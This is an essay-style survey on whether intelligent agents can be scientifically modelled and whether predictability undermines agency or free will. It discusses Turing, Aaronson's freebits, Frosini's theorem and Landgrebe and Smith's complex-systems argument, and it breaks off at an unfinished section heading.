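# Whether intelligent agents can be modelled scientifically, and how predictability bears on agency

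## The argument and the terms it uses

A scientific model of a system is a description people can use to work out how the system will behave. Astronomers have such models for eclipses, and engineers have them for bridges. Philosophers of science and of mind ask whether there could also be one for an intelligent agent, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a computer program. Their question overlaps with much older arguments about free will. Most of the dispute is about prediction. Some writers hold that if someone could calculate everything a thing will do, it would be just a machine. Others think a predictable thing can still be an agent, since people routinely predict one another without taking one another for machines.

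The sceptical line of thought runs in four steps:

1. A complete scientific model of a system predicts every output of the system from its inputs.
2. Anything that a model predicts in that way is a mechanism.
3. An intelligent agent is more than a mechanism.
4. So there is no complete model of an intelligent agent. If somebody does produce a complete model of a thing, the thing was not an agent in the first place.

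This argument is a reconstruction from authors who each hold some of its steps and might well reject the rest. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, comes closest to step 2. He calls a physical system "mechanistic" unless it is unpredictable in a certain strong sense, and he regards whether people are unpredictable in that sense as an open scientific question. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), holds something like step 3, on grounds that have little to do with prediction. He argues that an organism acts on its own behalf and keeps itself going, while a program that reproduces its behaviour matches only somebody's description of that behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write about AI safety, suspect a trade-off between how intelligent a system is and how predictable it is. Their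 view resembles the whole argument but is weaker and a matter of degree. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects the thought behind step 2. He argues that to find out whether an AI system has free will, we should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that chooses between alternatives, and that its unpredictability is irrelevant.

The conclusion follows only if "predicts" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2 and "mechanism" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

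### Agents, mechanisms and models

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, based on what it takes to be true. AI researchers commonly define an intelligent agent as one that can reach its goals in many different environments. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reserves "agency" for the process and "agent" for the system whose internal architecture makes it capable of it.

Definitions in the literature are looser or stricter than this one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects several from computer science. Maes (1993) defined an agent as any system that tries to fulfil a set of goals. Russell and Norvig (1995) used a very broad definition, which includes anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996) were stricter and required the system to act over time, on its own agenda,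 and so as to affect what it will sense later. Bruiger is stricter still. He calls a guided missile a tool because the goal it seeks belongs to the people who built it.

A mechanism is a system whose parts, and the causal rules they follow, fully explain its behaviour without reference to goals or reasons. A clock is the usual example. An input-output model is a rule that gives the system's response to each input without explaining how the response comes about. The input has to include the system's history. For example, an old-fashioned thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and in between leaves it as it was. At 20 degrees, whether the heating is on depends on whether the room was last below 19 or above 21.

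These definitions already open a gap in step 2. A complete input-output model contains nothing about parts or causes, so its success does not by itself show that parts and causes are all there is. Someone who wants step 2 has to add a reason for thinking so. (Aaronson avoids the gap by defining "mechanistic" in terms of prediction, but then step 3 needs a fresh defence, because it is no longer obvious that an agent must be more than *that*.)

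One difficulty with step 3 is that "agent" and "mechanism" may not exclude each other. *Agents and Devices* (2018) assumes that every physical system can be described both ways. Its method fits a record of what a system observed and did in two ways. The first fit finds the goal that best accounts for the actions, assuming that the system nearly always takes the best step towards it. The second finds the mechanical rule that best maps each situation to an action, assuming that the system nearly always obeys the rule. Combining the probability of the record under each fit with the observer's prior assumptions gives a probability that the system is an agent, so the answer is a matter of degree and may differ between observers. If that is the right way to use the words, step 3 means only that a description in terms of goals fits some systems better, and a mechanical description could still be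 true of them.

The argument leaves open the problem of inscrutable agents, agents whose workings nobody can read and whose future behaviour the available tests cannot determine.

### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the total state of the world at one time fix every later state. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write it as a function:

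U<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>L</sub>(U<sub>0</sub>)

Here U<sub>0</sub> is the state of the universe at the start, U<sub>t</sub> is its state at a later time t, and f<sub>L</sub> is the law-like rule that leads from one to the other. The formula has no term for a predictor. Predictability concerns what somebody could work out, and the formula and predictability can each hold without the other.

The habit of equating determinism with predictability goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intelligence that knows every force and every position and can therefore predict the whole future. No finite creature has that knowledge. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, gives the standard example of chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Forecasting one further stage of such a system requires an exponential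 increase in the accuracy of the initial measurement, so forecasts soon fail even if the laws are deterministic. Conversely, a lump of radioactive metal decays at a very dependable rate although, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when any one atom will decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for human beings and other finite predictors.

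The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Aaronson disagree about whether determinism or predictability should worry someone who cares about agency. According to the Encyclopedia, the worry is that the distant past and the laws of nature fix what people do, whether or not anyone predicts it. Aaronson finds that kind of determinism unthreatening, because one can always claim that the future is written in an encyclopedia only God can read, and no discovery could refute this. He would rather know whether a physical machine could make the predictions. The four-step argument, at least as worded, is closer to Aaronson's view, because it is about models that predict, and a proof that the world is deterministic would not supply one.

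### Four things "predictable" can mean

Eagle defines a prediction as relative to a predictor and a theory. The predictor supplies the system's present state, in as much detail as they can discern, and the length of time that will pass. The theory then gives a probability for each state the system might be in at the end of that time. A claim that something is "predictable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and in how much detail. People complete the claim differently in four respects.

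Aaronson counts a system as predictable if any technology that the laws of physics permit, however remote, could predict it without destroying it. Eagle thinks practical limits matter more, because creatures make predictions in order to act, and an account that ignores what they can really measure and compute leaves out the reason prediction is of interest.

A prediction can be exact or probabilistic. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is probabilistic, and one can check it against many days with the same forecast. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can reliably assign even probabilities. Aaronson uses "unpredictable" in this strong sense, which he means to exclude radioactive atoms and probably the weather.

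Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external predictor, which stands outside the universe and affects nothing in it, from an embedded one, which the agent can interact with. An embedded predictor's predictions are events in the world, so the person they are about can learn of them.

Predicting an agent's next action is different from predicting the eventual result. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. We can know that its next move will bring it closer to winning without knowing what the move will be. They warn against taking too much comfort from this, because knowing a system's aim already means having predicted much of its behaviour, and someone must first establish that aim.

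### A thermostat, a chess program and a friend at lunch

A thermostat is predictable in nearly every sense. Anyone who knows its two thresholds and its present state can read a thermometer and say exactly what it will do. Announcing the prediction makes no difference, because the thermostat responds only to temperature. The exact minute the heating will come on tomorrow is harder to predict, because it depends on the weather and on who leaves a door open. It is easier to predict that the room will stay at about 20 degrees. Newer thermostats make some predictions themselves to hold their target temperature, yet *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent.

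The best example for the chess program ran without a computer. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) recounts an experiment that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948. An operator works out chess moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. A rather poor player in another room receives the moves and has to guess whether they come from the rules or from another poor player. Turing reported that he had done a version of this experiment and that the guess could be quite difficult. The operator can derive every move exactly, but the player in the other room cannot, even though both are dealing with the same system.

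However, the operator finds the move by running the program. Eagle dismisses a related case, in which a system is used to simulate its own future, as prediction by cheating. By contrast, a human playing a strong modern engine cannot name its next move but can be nearly certain of losing. If the programmer lets the engine choose at random between equally good moves, nobody can predict exactly which it will choose, but they can still give the probabilities. For Aaronson, the engine is still predictable in the relevant way, because his standard example of such a system is a computer with a random-number generator.

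If a friend orders lentil soup every day, someone who knows nothing about brains can predict the order almost without error. But the regularity covers only one situation. A complete model would also have to predict what the friend does when the soup has run out, when the doctor has forbidden salt, or when a colleague at the next table says "lentil soup again, I suppose". That remark is an embedded prediction, and it may be enough to make the friend order the omelette. The exceptions have no obvious end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts, unless the phone rings with terrible news, an asteroid is about to hit the house, or he simply decides against it. It adds that the things that send Ted to the fridge, such as thirst and pleasant memories of other Saturdays, look more like good reasons for getting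 a beer than like outside forces pushing him. The same is true of the friend's reasons for ordering soup. A scientist with full knowledge of the friend's brain might be able to predict the exceptions as well. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that an outsider might in principle predict a choice between pasta and ratatouille in this way, but they doubt that it would help the person choosing, because the calculation would take far more work than making up their mind.

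### What this does to the argument

If "predictable" means predictable in practice by somebody, step 2 implies that the friend is a mechanism at lunchtime, and that Turing's chess rules are a mechanism for the operator and possibly an agent for the opponent. Some people accept that. The forum post *agency is bugs and uncertainty* proposes that agency is often just the observer's failure to explain and predict, and so varies with the observer. One commenter replied with the counterexample of a simulated robot they had written that hunts for food. They knew exactly how it worked and were still willing to grant it a limited sort of agency.

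Defining predictability as exact prediction in principle causes the opposite problem. If quantum mechanics is right, radioactive atoms are unpredictable in this sense, so being unpredictable doesn't distinguish agents from atoms. Aaronson's stronger test excludes the atoms. Step 2 is most worth taking seriously when read in terms of this test, but nobody knows whether people or animals pass it.

An external predictor can predict everything in a deterministic universe, so steps 2 and 3 together would imply that such a universe contains no agents. Anyone who thinks deliberation is possible in a deterministic universe will therefore reject step 2. With an embedded predictor, the argument no longer bears on intelligence, because a trivial program can defeat the predictor by doing the opposite of any announced prediction.

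Predictions of results raise a different problem. People expect the chess engine to win because they know what it is trying to do. A model that predicts in this way relies on goals, so its success doesn't support the claim that the system is a mechanism as defined above. Like most scientific models, it is also incomplete in the sense of step 1. Thermodynamics, in Eagle's example, succeeds without giving the position and momentum of each particle.

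If the argument still succeeds, and no model can capture part of an agent, how could anyone check what that part will do? Bruiger raises a practical version of this question, asking how anyone can trust the judgment of machines cleverer than people when the considerations behind it are unintelligible.

One view is that if we can predict a thing completely, we no longer have a reason to call it intelligent or free. Turing voiced this view in some of his remarks, and Aaronson approaches it from physics. A second view is that minds, or living things generally, are not the kind of system that a mathematical model can capture. A third view draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. It holds that agents are predictable because they are agents, and that anyone who knows what they want and believe can usually work out what they will do.

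## The view that full prediction removes intelligence or agency

Anyone who thinks prediction removes intelligence or agency has to say who is predicting. Alan Turing had in mind an ordinary observer, such as someone who has worked out a program's rules, so the same thing can seem intelligent to one person and mechanical to another. Aaronson, a computer scientist, means the best predicting machine the laws of physics allow, so the answer does not depend on who is watching.

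### Turing and the person who knows the rules

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. We feel little temptation to see intelligence in it if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have no plan. So two people may judge the same object differently because one has found out its rules and the other hasn't.

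Turing follows this remark with a chess experiment in which both people take part. One operates a pencil-and-paper program, and the other plays against it and sees only the moves. If the remark is right, the opponent will be more willing than the operator to credit the program with intelligence.

Turing said something similar about brains in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. He said that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand, though he may not have endorsed that definition. Taken literally, it is hard to accept, because it implies that a person's mental processes would stop counting as thinking once neuroscientists explained them, even if nothing in the person's brain had changed.

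In his 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional" idea rather than a mathematical one. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, explains that whether a mathematical concept applies to an object depends only on the object's properties. For an emotional concept, the judge's state of mind and training matter just as much, where "training" means how much the judge knows about that kind of object.

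The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks this was more than a remark about psychology. She argues that Turing treated both intelligence and free will as response-dependent concepts, whose correct application depends partly on how observers respond. For example, on a response-dependent account of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. A similar account of intelligence requires specifying whose responses count and in what conditions, and Proudfoot takes both from the imitation game, the test Turing published in 1950.

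In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator types questions to a computer and a human, both out of sight, and must tell from the answers which is which. In an earlier round, a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator. The computer passes if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man did. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine that passes is intelligent, as long as the game takes place in the actual world and the interrogator is average. The actual-world condition excludes imaginary machines, such as a stored list of answers too long for anyone to build. An average interrogator is one who is not an expert on machines. Turing himself required this, presumably because an expert could explain and predict too much of the machine's behaviour.

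This last condition makes it harder to use Turing in support of the four-step argument. If only an average interrogator's response counts, an engineer who can predict the program's every answer is the wrong judge. On this account, the program is still intelligent even if the engineer feels no temptation to call it that.

Wheeler agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view of intelligence but rejects the version Proudfoot attributes to him. Proudfoot holds that evidence about a machine's inner computation is never evidence that it is intelligent. That would be right if intelligence were like redness, which consists only in producing the right response in the right people. Wheeler compares intelligence to water instead. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but the substance they had identified turned out to be H<sub>2</sub>O, and its chemical nature now settles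 what counts as water. Similarly, the interrogator's verdict would provisionally identify a machine as intelligent, and facts about its inner workings could confirm or overturn that verdict. Wheeler argues that this is the better reading of Turing and also gives him a more defensible position.

If Wheeler is right, someone who discovers the rules of a machine's behaviour may have discovered what its intelligence consists of. Similarly, chemists learned what water is made of without concluding that water does not exist. So neither reading supports the claim that successfully predicting a thing's behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. Turing's remark is more plausible as a claim about how people judge intelligence, which psychologists can test.

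### Frosini's theorem about limited observers

Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, defines the observer mathematically and proves that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be unpredictable to an observer with limited powers. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the argument is in the definitions.

The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. Within it Frosini defines these terms:

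- An **observer** is a function that turns each state of the whole grid into a pair (e, v), where e is the state in which the observer perceives the entity and v is the state in which the observer perceives its environment. Both come from finite lists. The list for e includes 0, which means "absent".
- An **entity** is an unbroken run of moments at which e is not 0, taken to be as long as possible.
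- The entity's **intelligence** is q, the number of steps for which it survives. A run of ten moments has q = 9.
- The entity is **contradictory** if the observer perceives the same pair (e, v) at two moments in the run but a different e at the moment after each.
- The environment is **deterministic** if the same pair is always followed by the same v.

Let k be the number of entity states on the observer's list multiplied by the number of environment states. Frosini's theorem is that if the environment is deterministic, the entity does not last for ever, and q is greater than k, then the entity is contradictory.

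The run contains more moments than there are possible pairs, so by the pigeonhole principle some pair must occur twice. Suppose the entity is not contradictory. Then each pair fixes the next e and, because the environment is deterministic, the next v. Once a pair recurs, everything that followed it the first time must follow again, and this cycle repeats forever. The entity would then last forever, but it doesn't, so it must be contradictory.

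For example, a student might record every six hours whether a hamster is asleep, eating or running, and whether it is morning, afternoon, evening or night. The hamster has three possible states and its environment has four, which makes twelve possible pairs. The environment is deterministic because the times of day always follow the same order.

Suppose the hamster is still alive at the thirteenth look. Some pair of time of day and state must have come up twice, because looks 1, 5, 9 and 13 all fall in the morning and the hamster has only three possible states. Say it was asleep on the first and third mornings. If the hamster is not contradictory, being asleep in the morning always leads to the same state in the afternoon, which leads to the same state in the evening, and so on. The events of the first two days would then repeat forever, and the hamster would never die. Since hamsters do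 die, the student must have noted the same pair on two occasions and then seen different things happen next.

(Frosini counts "absent" as a state of the entity, so his k for this case is 4 × 4 = 16, and his theorem as stated applies only from the eighteenth look. The argument already works from the thirteenth, because a living hamster is never absent.)

Frosini concludes that the observer cannot predict what a contradictory entity will do, because the present pair does not determine it. So in a deterministic environment, anything intelligent enough is unpredictable to the observer.

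### Does survival time deserve to be called intelligence?

One objection to measuring intelligence by survival time is that a sequoia lives far longer than a person. Frosini replies that one has to choose a suitable model before measuring anything. The sequoia would not last long in a world whose dangers are the kind of problem people have to solve. To measure how well someone plays chess, we would model a world of chess games, where the dangers are her opponent's moves, and ignore her immune system. Likewise, one could measure a trading program by how long it survives in a simulated market.

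This is reasonable advice about measurement, but it doesn't help the theorem. The proof uses only the length of the run, so it holds just as well in a world where survival takes no intelligence. Suppose the hamster is a clockwork toy that has three positions and moves on by one at each look. It goes through all twelve pairs in three days, then repeats them in the same order until the spring breaks after a month and the student writes "absent". The student could have predicted every look except the last. Yet the toy is contradictory by Frosini's definition, because its last pair had come up several times before and had always led to the next position, but this time it leads to absence.

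Frosini has an answer to a similar case, a pendulum that swings for ever. He argues that a human observer would imagine somebody stopping the pendulum and notice that it does nothing to resist. He concludes that the right model is the observer's own brain, in which the pendulum survives only briefly. This answer might also work for the toy, but survival time would then reflect only the observer's prior opinion of what the thing can do.

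Frosini also uses "unpredictable" in a weak sense, because his observer sees only the present pair and has no memory beyond what that pair contains. A student who kept a diary might well predict that the hamster will be asleep on nine mornings out of ten. As Frosini notes, an observer with longer lists of states may also find fewer contradictions. His example is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected the main ideas of his first book. Many people would call that contradictory, but an expert who knew how his thinking had developed might be able to explain the change.

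Frosini also ran three computer experiments to show that contradictory behaviour is advantageous. In one, 1,000 simulated players each met the same 20 people. If both sides cooperated, each gained 2 points. If neither did, neither gained anything. If only one cooperated, that one lost 1 point and the other gained 1. Each player had an even chance of keeping the same stance throughout or switching at random. Frosini ran the experiment 100 times, and a player who switched won every time.

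However, the switchers had an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Players who never switched all met the same people, so they could finish with only two totals, one for constant cooperators and one for constant non-cooperators. If ten of the 20 people were cooperators, both totals were 10. A switcher who happened to cooperate with exactly the right ten people would score 20. With about 500 switchers trying different patterns, some were bound to be lucky. The experiment supports the more modest idea that varied behaviour can be useful, as it is for a rabbit that zigzags to escape a fox.

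The theorem is correct. It shows that an observer who can distinguish only a limited number of situations will eventually be wrong about anything that lasts long enough and then stops. Since this applies to clockwork toys as well as hamsters, it does not support the idea that prediction and intelligence exclude each other.

### Aaronson's prediction machine

A physical version of the view avoids these difficulties by not relying on a limited observer. Aaronson imagines a machine that scans Alice's brain without harming her and can then predict what she will do in any situation. If physics doesn't determine her choice, the machine only has to give the right probabilities, as quantum mechanics does for a radioactive atom. It could seal its predictions in an envelope for Alice to check after she has acted.

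If a machine like this worked in practice, Aaronson would find it hard to see why anyone should still say that Alice has free will. He would rather admit that "we now fully understand what makes this system tick". He considers being unpredictable to such a machine necessary for free will, but not sufficient. He knows that many people disagree and would call their actions free even if a computer in another room predicted them days ahead, provided that they had chosen those actions themselves. List is one of them, since he holds that a predictable choice is still a choice.

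Philosophers usually define compatibilism as the belief that free will is compatible with determinism. Aaronson thinks the real issue is whether free will is compatible with a universe that runs on impersonal mathematical laws, whether or not those laws involve chance. He then distinguishes two positions:

- **Weak compatibilism:** Alice can have free will in a universe that runs on such laws.
- **Strong compatibilism:** Alice can have free will even if somebody has actually built the machine that predicts her.

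Aaronson's view is consistent with weak compatibilism but not with strong compatibilism. He can therefore accept that Alice's brain obeys physics like everything else, because the laws alone are not enough to predict what she will do. A predictor also needs to know the state of her brain in enough detail, and Aaronson asks whether anything inside the universe could ever obtain that information.

He cares about the machine partly because he can find no practical difference between a perfect predictor of Alice and a second Alice, since both would respond to every situation exactly as she does. If such copies were possible, she could make a backup before climbing a dangerous mountain. She could also travel to Mars as a radio signal, though someone would then have to decide what to do with the original on Earth.

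These puzzles are good reasons to ask whether the machine is possible, but they fit badly with the idea that a successful prediction would show Alice to be a mere mechanism. If predicting her requires a second Alice, then whoever builds the machine has created another agent, and it isn't obvious why that should make the first Alice any less of one. Aaronson could reply that neither of them is free, but he would need a further argument.

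### Why chance is not enough

According to an old argument, free will makes no sense. Either earlier events determine a choice, so it isn't free, or nothing determines it, so it is random, and a random event isn't free either. Some philosophers and scientists have tried to answer this argument by finding a role for quantum randomness in the brain. Aaronson thinks they are mistaken, because radioactive decay is also random but follows exact probabilities, and nobody thinks it makes an atom free.

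He adds the example of a robot that uses radioactive decay to generate random numbers. Suppose an engineer replaces the radioactive material with a program whose numbers only look random, and changes nothing else. It would be strange to say that the robot had free will before the swap and lost it afterwards.

Aaronson responds that not everything undetermined is random in this sense. Nearly everyone will agree that the last digit of the Dow Jones index three weeks from now has a probability of one half of being even. But there is no probability that all reasonable people would accept for humans making contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years, which makes this a case of Knightian uncertainty.

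Programmers already have to treat random numbers and user input differently. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator produces 3456 may not matter much, because the programmer can calculate how rarely that will happen. A bug that appears only when a user types 3456 could be serious, because for all the programmer knows, 3456 is the one number this user cares about.

Some people deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that you can work out what probability a rational person gives to life on Mars from the bets they accept, even if they claim to have no opinion. Aaronson answers that a rational person may decline both sides of a bet. Two rational people can also start from different probabilities, and no rule of reasoning shows whose starting probabilities are right.

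That is a fair defence of the concept, but a machine could still start with probabilities that nobody else accepts and correctly predict thousands of Alice's choices. To rule this out, Aaronson needs a physical reason why even the best possible machine could not get the information it would need.

### The no-cloning theorem

The reason he proposes is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no physical process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that fix the probabilities of what a measurement will show. Suppose that a copying machine works for the two simple states, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what happens to a combination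 follows from what happens to its parts. The machine must therefore turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies of the combination would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are different unless α or β is zero, so the machine fails whenever both are nonzero. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single bit of information and destroys the rest.

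Suppose some of Alice's choices depend on quantum states in or around her brain. A scanner could not record those states without disturbing them. Aaronson wants an obstacle of this kind because no future technology can get round a law of physics. If the objection were only that brains are too complicated to scan, somebody could always imagine a swarm of tiny robots that will manage it in a thousand years.

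But the predictor might not need to copy the state. If a photon that reaches Alice comes from a laser, the predictor can infer the photon's state by examining the laser, which is large and easy to measure without harm. To rule this out too, Aaronson has to suppose that some quantum states date back to the beginning of the universe and never passed through anything a predictor could have measured safely. He calls such a qubit a "freebit". Nobody could even assign it reliable probabilities, because nobody knows the exact initial state of the universe.

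A freebit would also have to affect what Alice does. Aaronson describes how a single photon might do so. An electron absorbs it, a few molecules move slightly, and a channel opens in the wall of a nerve cell. The cell then fires and sets off others. He claims only that nothing currently known rules this out, not that it happens, and he rejects the idea that the brain is a quantum computer.

The weather also magnifies tiny disturbances, but Aaronson doesn't think this makes it free. He argues that an extra butterfly may change whether there is a storm in Shanghai next year but will hardly change the *probability* of a storm, since the forecast already accounts for millions of other small disturbances. In a brain, one nerve cell on the verge of firing might change the probabilities themselves, and a single very bad decision can affect the rest of a person's life.

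### What would refute Aaronson

Aaronson considers it a strength of his proposal that discoveries could refute it. The clearest refutation would be a science of psychology that predicted people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, or that gave equally reliable probabilities. The proposal would also fail if small quantum events took far too long to affect behaviour. He thinks a delay of ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not. It would also fail if each of those events left other traces in the world, because a machine could measure the traces without disturbing the brain.

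Physicists could refute Aaronson's freebit proposal without studying brains. They might show that every quantum state that influences a brain comes from some earlier large-scale object, as a photon can come from a laser. Or they might find a simple description of the early universe that ruled out freebits, although Aaronson allows that uncertainty about our own place in the universe might still save his proposal.

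All these discoveries would count against the claim that people are free in Aaronson's sense, but they wouldn't bear on his other claim, that free will requires this sort of freedom. If someone built the machine and it worked, Aaronson would conclude that Alice has no free will, while a strong compatibilist would conclude that free people can be predictable. They would agree about every experimental result but disagree about what "free will" means. Aaronson more or less accepts this, since he presents the requirement as his personal view and says he will settle for the weaker claim that unpredictability has *something* to do with free will.

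### Unpredictable and stupid

Unpredictability is not sufficient for intelligence, since a random-number generator is about as unpredictable as anything can be and has no intelligence. Neither Turing nor Aaronson holds that it is sufficient. Turing said that we are also little tempted to see intelligence where there seems to be no plan. On Aaronson's account, a random-number generator isn't even unpredictable in the right way, because its probabilities are known.

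Aaronson considers a harder version of the objection. Suppose a computer runs a deterministic AI program that converses so well that nobody suspects it is a program. Sensors record the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room, and the program uses them to break ties between roughly equal options. If the gerbil's movements are unpredictable in the strong, Knightian sense, the whole system is both intelligent and unpredictable. If someone then unplugs the box, the program converses as well as before, but anybody with a copy of its code can predict it. It seems absurd that a gerbil could have given the program a capacity for freedom. If it is absurd, it is unclear why similar disturbances inside a skull would give a person that capacity.

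Aaronson calls this the most serious of the objections aimed specifically at his proposal. He replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, because the computer would run exactly the same program with another gerbil or an ordinary random-number generator in its place. A brain may have no such clean division. Robots that tried to record everything relevant to Alice's thinking might have to measure smaller and smaller features, until they reached quantum states and altered what they were trying to record. He admits that this reply is not conclusive, because the smallest features that matter to thinking may be far larger than the scale at which quantum effects interfere with measurement. A scanner could then copy all of Alice's thinking and leave out only the noise.

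Even if Aaronson is right about brains, the reply explains only why nobody could copy Alice, not how an unpredictable disturbance makes a decision more her own. By his own account, freebits need not help explain how a brain is organised or why it works well, and nothing in his proposal would stop a digital computer from passing Turing's test. So his argument, if it succeeds, bears on freedom but not on intelligence. He does think that a program that passed the test would go back to looking "crude and automaton-like" to anyone who could read, trace and copy its code. Turing said something similar in 1948, and Aaronson's claim can be answered in the same way, by pointing out that the change is in the observer.

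He also asks whether a robot's lack of freebits would make him willing to shoot it while it pleaded for its life. His answer depends on whether other copies exist rather than on freedom. He thinks it is a grave wrong to destroy a complex and irreplaceable store of thoughts and experience, so he would treat deleting the last copy of a simulated human brain as murder. If other copies exist, he thinks deleting one is at worst like damaging property.

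Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from the criterion that an entity isn't an agent if a short formula can describe its behaviour. He makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given record. The complexity of the record of everything an agent has done must keep growing in proportion to time, so that the agent is always adding something that its past did not contain.

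By itself, this criterion again admits the random-number generator. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record, and each further toss adds about one bit. A thermostat might also qualify. A list of the times it switched the heating on over ten years would be hard to compress, but only because the weather was irregular.

Kapelko combines this criterion with another common definition, on which an agent is an optimiser that makes and carries out plans for long-term goals. This excludes the coin but produces a paradox. A perfect optimiser always does the rational thing, so someone who knows its goal can predict it. By the first criterion, an entity that becomes this good at pursuing its goals is no longer an agent.

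Kapelko's solution is that an agent consists of both its source code and everything it has experienced, so an observer who knows the optimiser's formula cannot predict it without its entire history. This is plausible for people, whose choices depend on what has happened to them. But it means he can no longer claim that agents are unpredictable, because an observer with both the formula and the history could predict them. A complete input-output model has to include the system's history, even when the system is an old-fashioned thermostat. Kapelko's agent could therefore have a complete model, and his criterion rules out only a short one.

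## The view that minds cannot be captured in a mathematical model

Kapelko's criterion still allows a long model of an agent that includes the agent's whole history. Other writers think no mathematical model, however long, could capture a mind. Their arguments come from the theory of complex systems, biology and the philosophy of mind, and they do not all deny the same thing.

Someone who says that science cannot capture the mind may mean that nobody can predict what a mind will do, that nobody can explain what it has done, or that nobody can build one. These claims are separate. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but cannot build one. An investigator can explain a car crash that nobody could have predicted. Bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

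### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build an AI with human-level intelligence. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
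2. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they argue that we cannot use those laws to calculate what it will do. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, and Landgrebe and Smith think that modelling a complex system is impossible in the same strict sense. On their view, faster computers would make no difference.

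*An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) uses "complex" in a special sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", which include steam engines, cars and all computer programs. A logic system has a fixed set of variables, and its parts interact the same way wherever it is. The solar system is nearly a logic system, since the planets would keep their orbits if the whole system moved a few light weeks closer to the nearest stars.

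Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains each one and gives the example from cell chemistry below. The examples of the child, the playground and the housefly are Landgrebe and Smith's own.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The system gains and loses parts, and new kinds of behaviour appear | A child learns to walk, then to swim and to play tag |
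| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts interact in different ways | Proteins, enzymes and energy-carrying molecules each have their own role in a cell, while planets differ only in mass and motion |
| Overlay of forces | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls on a person's blood while electrical forces act between its molecules |
| Non-ergodicity | Longer observation does not reveal stable statistics | The patterns of play in a school playground can change at any moment |
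| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, but a person who eats stays warm |
| Dependence on context | The system works differently in different surroundings | A housefly behaves erratically when a window pane traps it |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones later | A small disturbance in the air alters the weather weeks afterwards |

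Non-ergodicity matters most for machine learning, because a trained system has to learn from a representative sample. If the patterns in human conversation can change at any time, recordings of past conversations are a poor guide to future ones, however many recordings there are. Landgrebe and Smith concluded in 2021 that nobody could build a program that converses as spontaneously as a person does. They drew a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in downtown San Francisco, where a flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball.

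So they deny that prediction is possible, and infer that construction is impossible too. But they allow that we can describe and explain some of what happens when people talk.

### Is there a proof?

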